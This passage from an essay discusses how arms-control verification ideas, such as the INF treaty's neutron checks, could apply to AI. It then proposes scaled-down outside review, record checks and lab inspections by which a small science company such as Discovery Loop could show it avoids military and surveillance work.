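Arms control treaties are a model for how parties that don't trust each other can check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned certain missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but its warheads were arranged differently. Inspectors could tell which missile they had by measuring the neutrons coming from it, without taking it apart.

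Inspectors have no equivalent instrument for AI that could show whether a model in a data centre is being used to plan drug trials or air strikes. Some researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. They add that private companies lead AI development, that small laboratories can make advances, and that the technology may change while diplomats are still negotiating.

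They therefore doubt that it is time for an arms control treaty on AI. In the meantime, they point to confidence-building measures, which Cold War governments used to reduce risk by being more open with each other without agreeing to limits. They also call on AI researchers to develop better ways of verifying limits. Those methods are not ready to use, and they are meant for governments, which have an incentive to let inspectors in because they want to inspect their rivals in return. A company that promises to stay civilian has no rival offering such an exchange, and has to invite inspectors at its own expense.

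Even with a perfect test of a model's abilities, inspectors would still need records of customers and use to check a company's scope.

### What a small science company could adopt

Turner designed his review body for a very large company. The body's seven members would each spend at least a fifth of their time on it, and at least four full-time staff would support them. That adds up to more than five full-time jobs, which would be about an eighth of the workforce at Discovery Loop.

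A small company that refuses all military and surveillance work needs much less outside checking than one that accepts some, because nobody has to judge how much human control over an air strike is appropriate. It could appoint one or two outside reviewers and show them every contract, customer and project description. If the company runs a few hundred projects a year, the reviewers could read every description and sample only the logs. An accountant could separately compare the customer list with lists of defence agencies and contractors.

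Several of Turner's rules would work for a company this size with little change. The company could keep its model on its own servers, require resellers to pass its restrictions on to their customers, and let any employee ask whether a project complies. It could give 30 days' notice before weakening the rules. It should publish the notice and the yearly report as well as sending them to staff, and let the reviewers publish their conclusions without managers approving the wording. Customers' research can stay confidential if the report gives only the number of customers of each type, the projects refused and the breaches found.

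The company could also state that it has no facility clearance, the approval that an American company generally needs before the government will give it classified information. A reviewer could confirm this from the company's records. Without a clearance, the company itself could not do most classified work, though a contractor could still use the company's commercial products on a classified network.

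Companies with robotic laboratories are easier to inspect than companies that sell only software, because their machines use chemicals and leave samples behind. An inspector can compare the purchases and the contents of the freezers with the list of declared projects. International inspectors already visit chemical plants to check that they are not making weapons. A visit could expose undeclared work on a poison or an explosive, but it would not reveal what a customer later does with an alloy. Discovery Loop's experiments run entirely on computers for now, so its reviewers would have only code, contracts and logs to examine.
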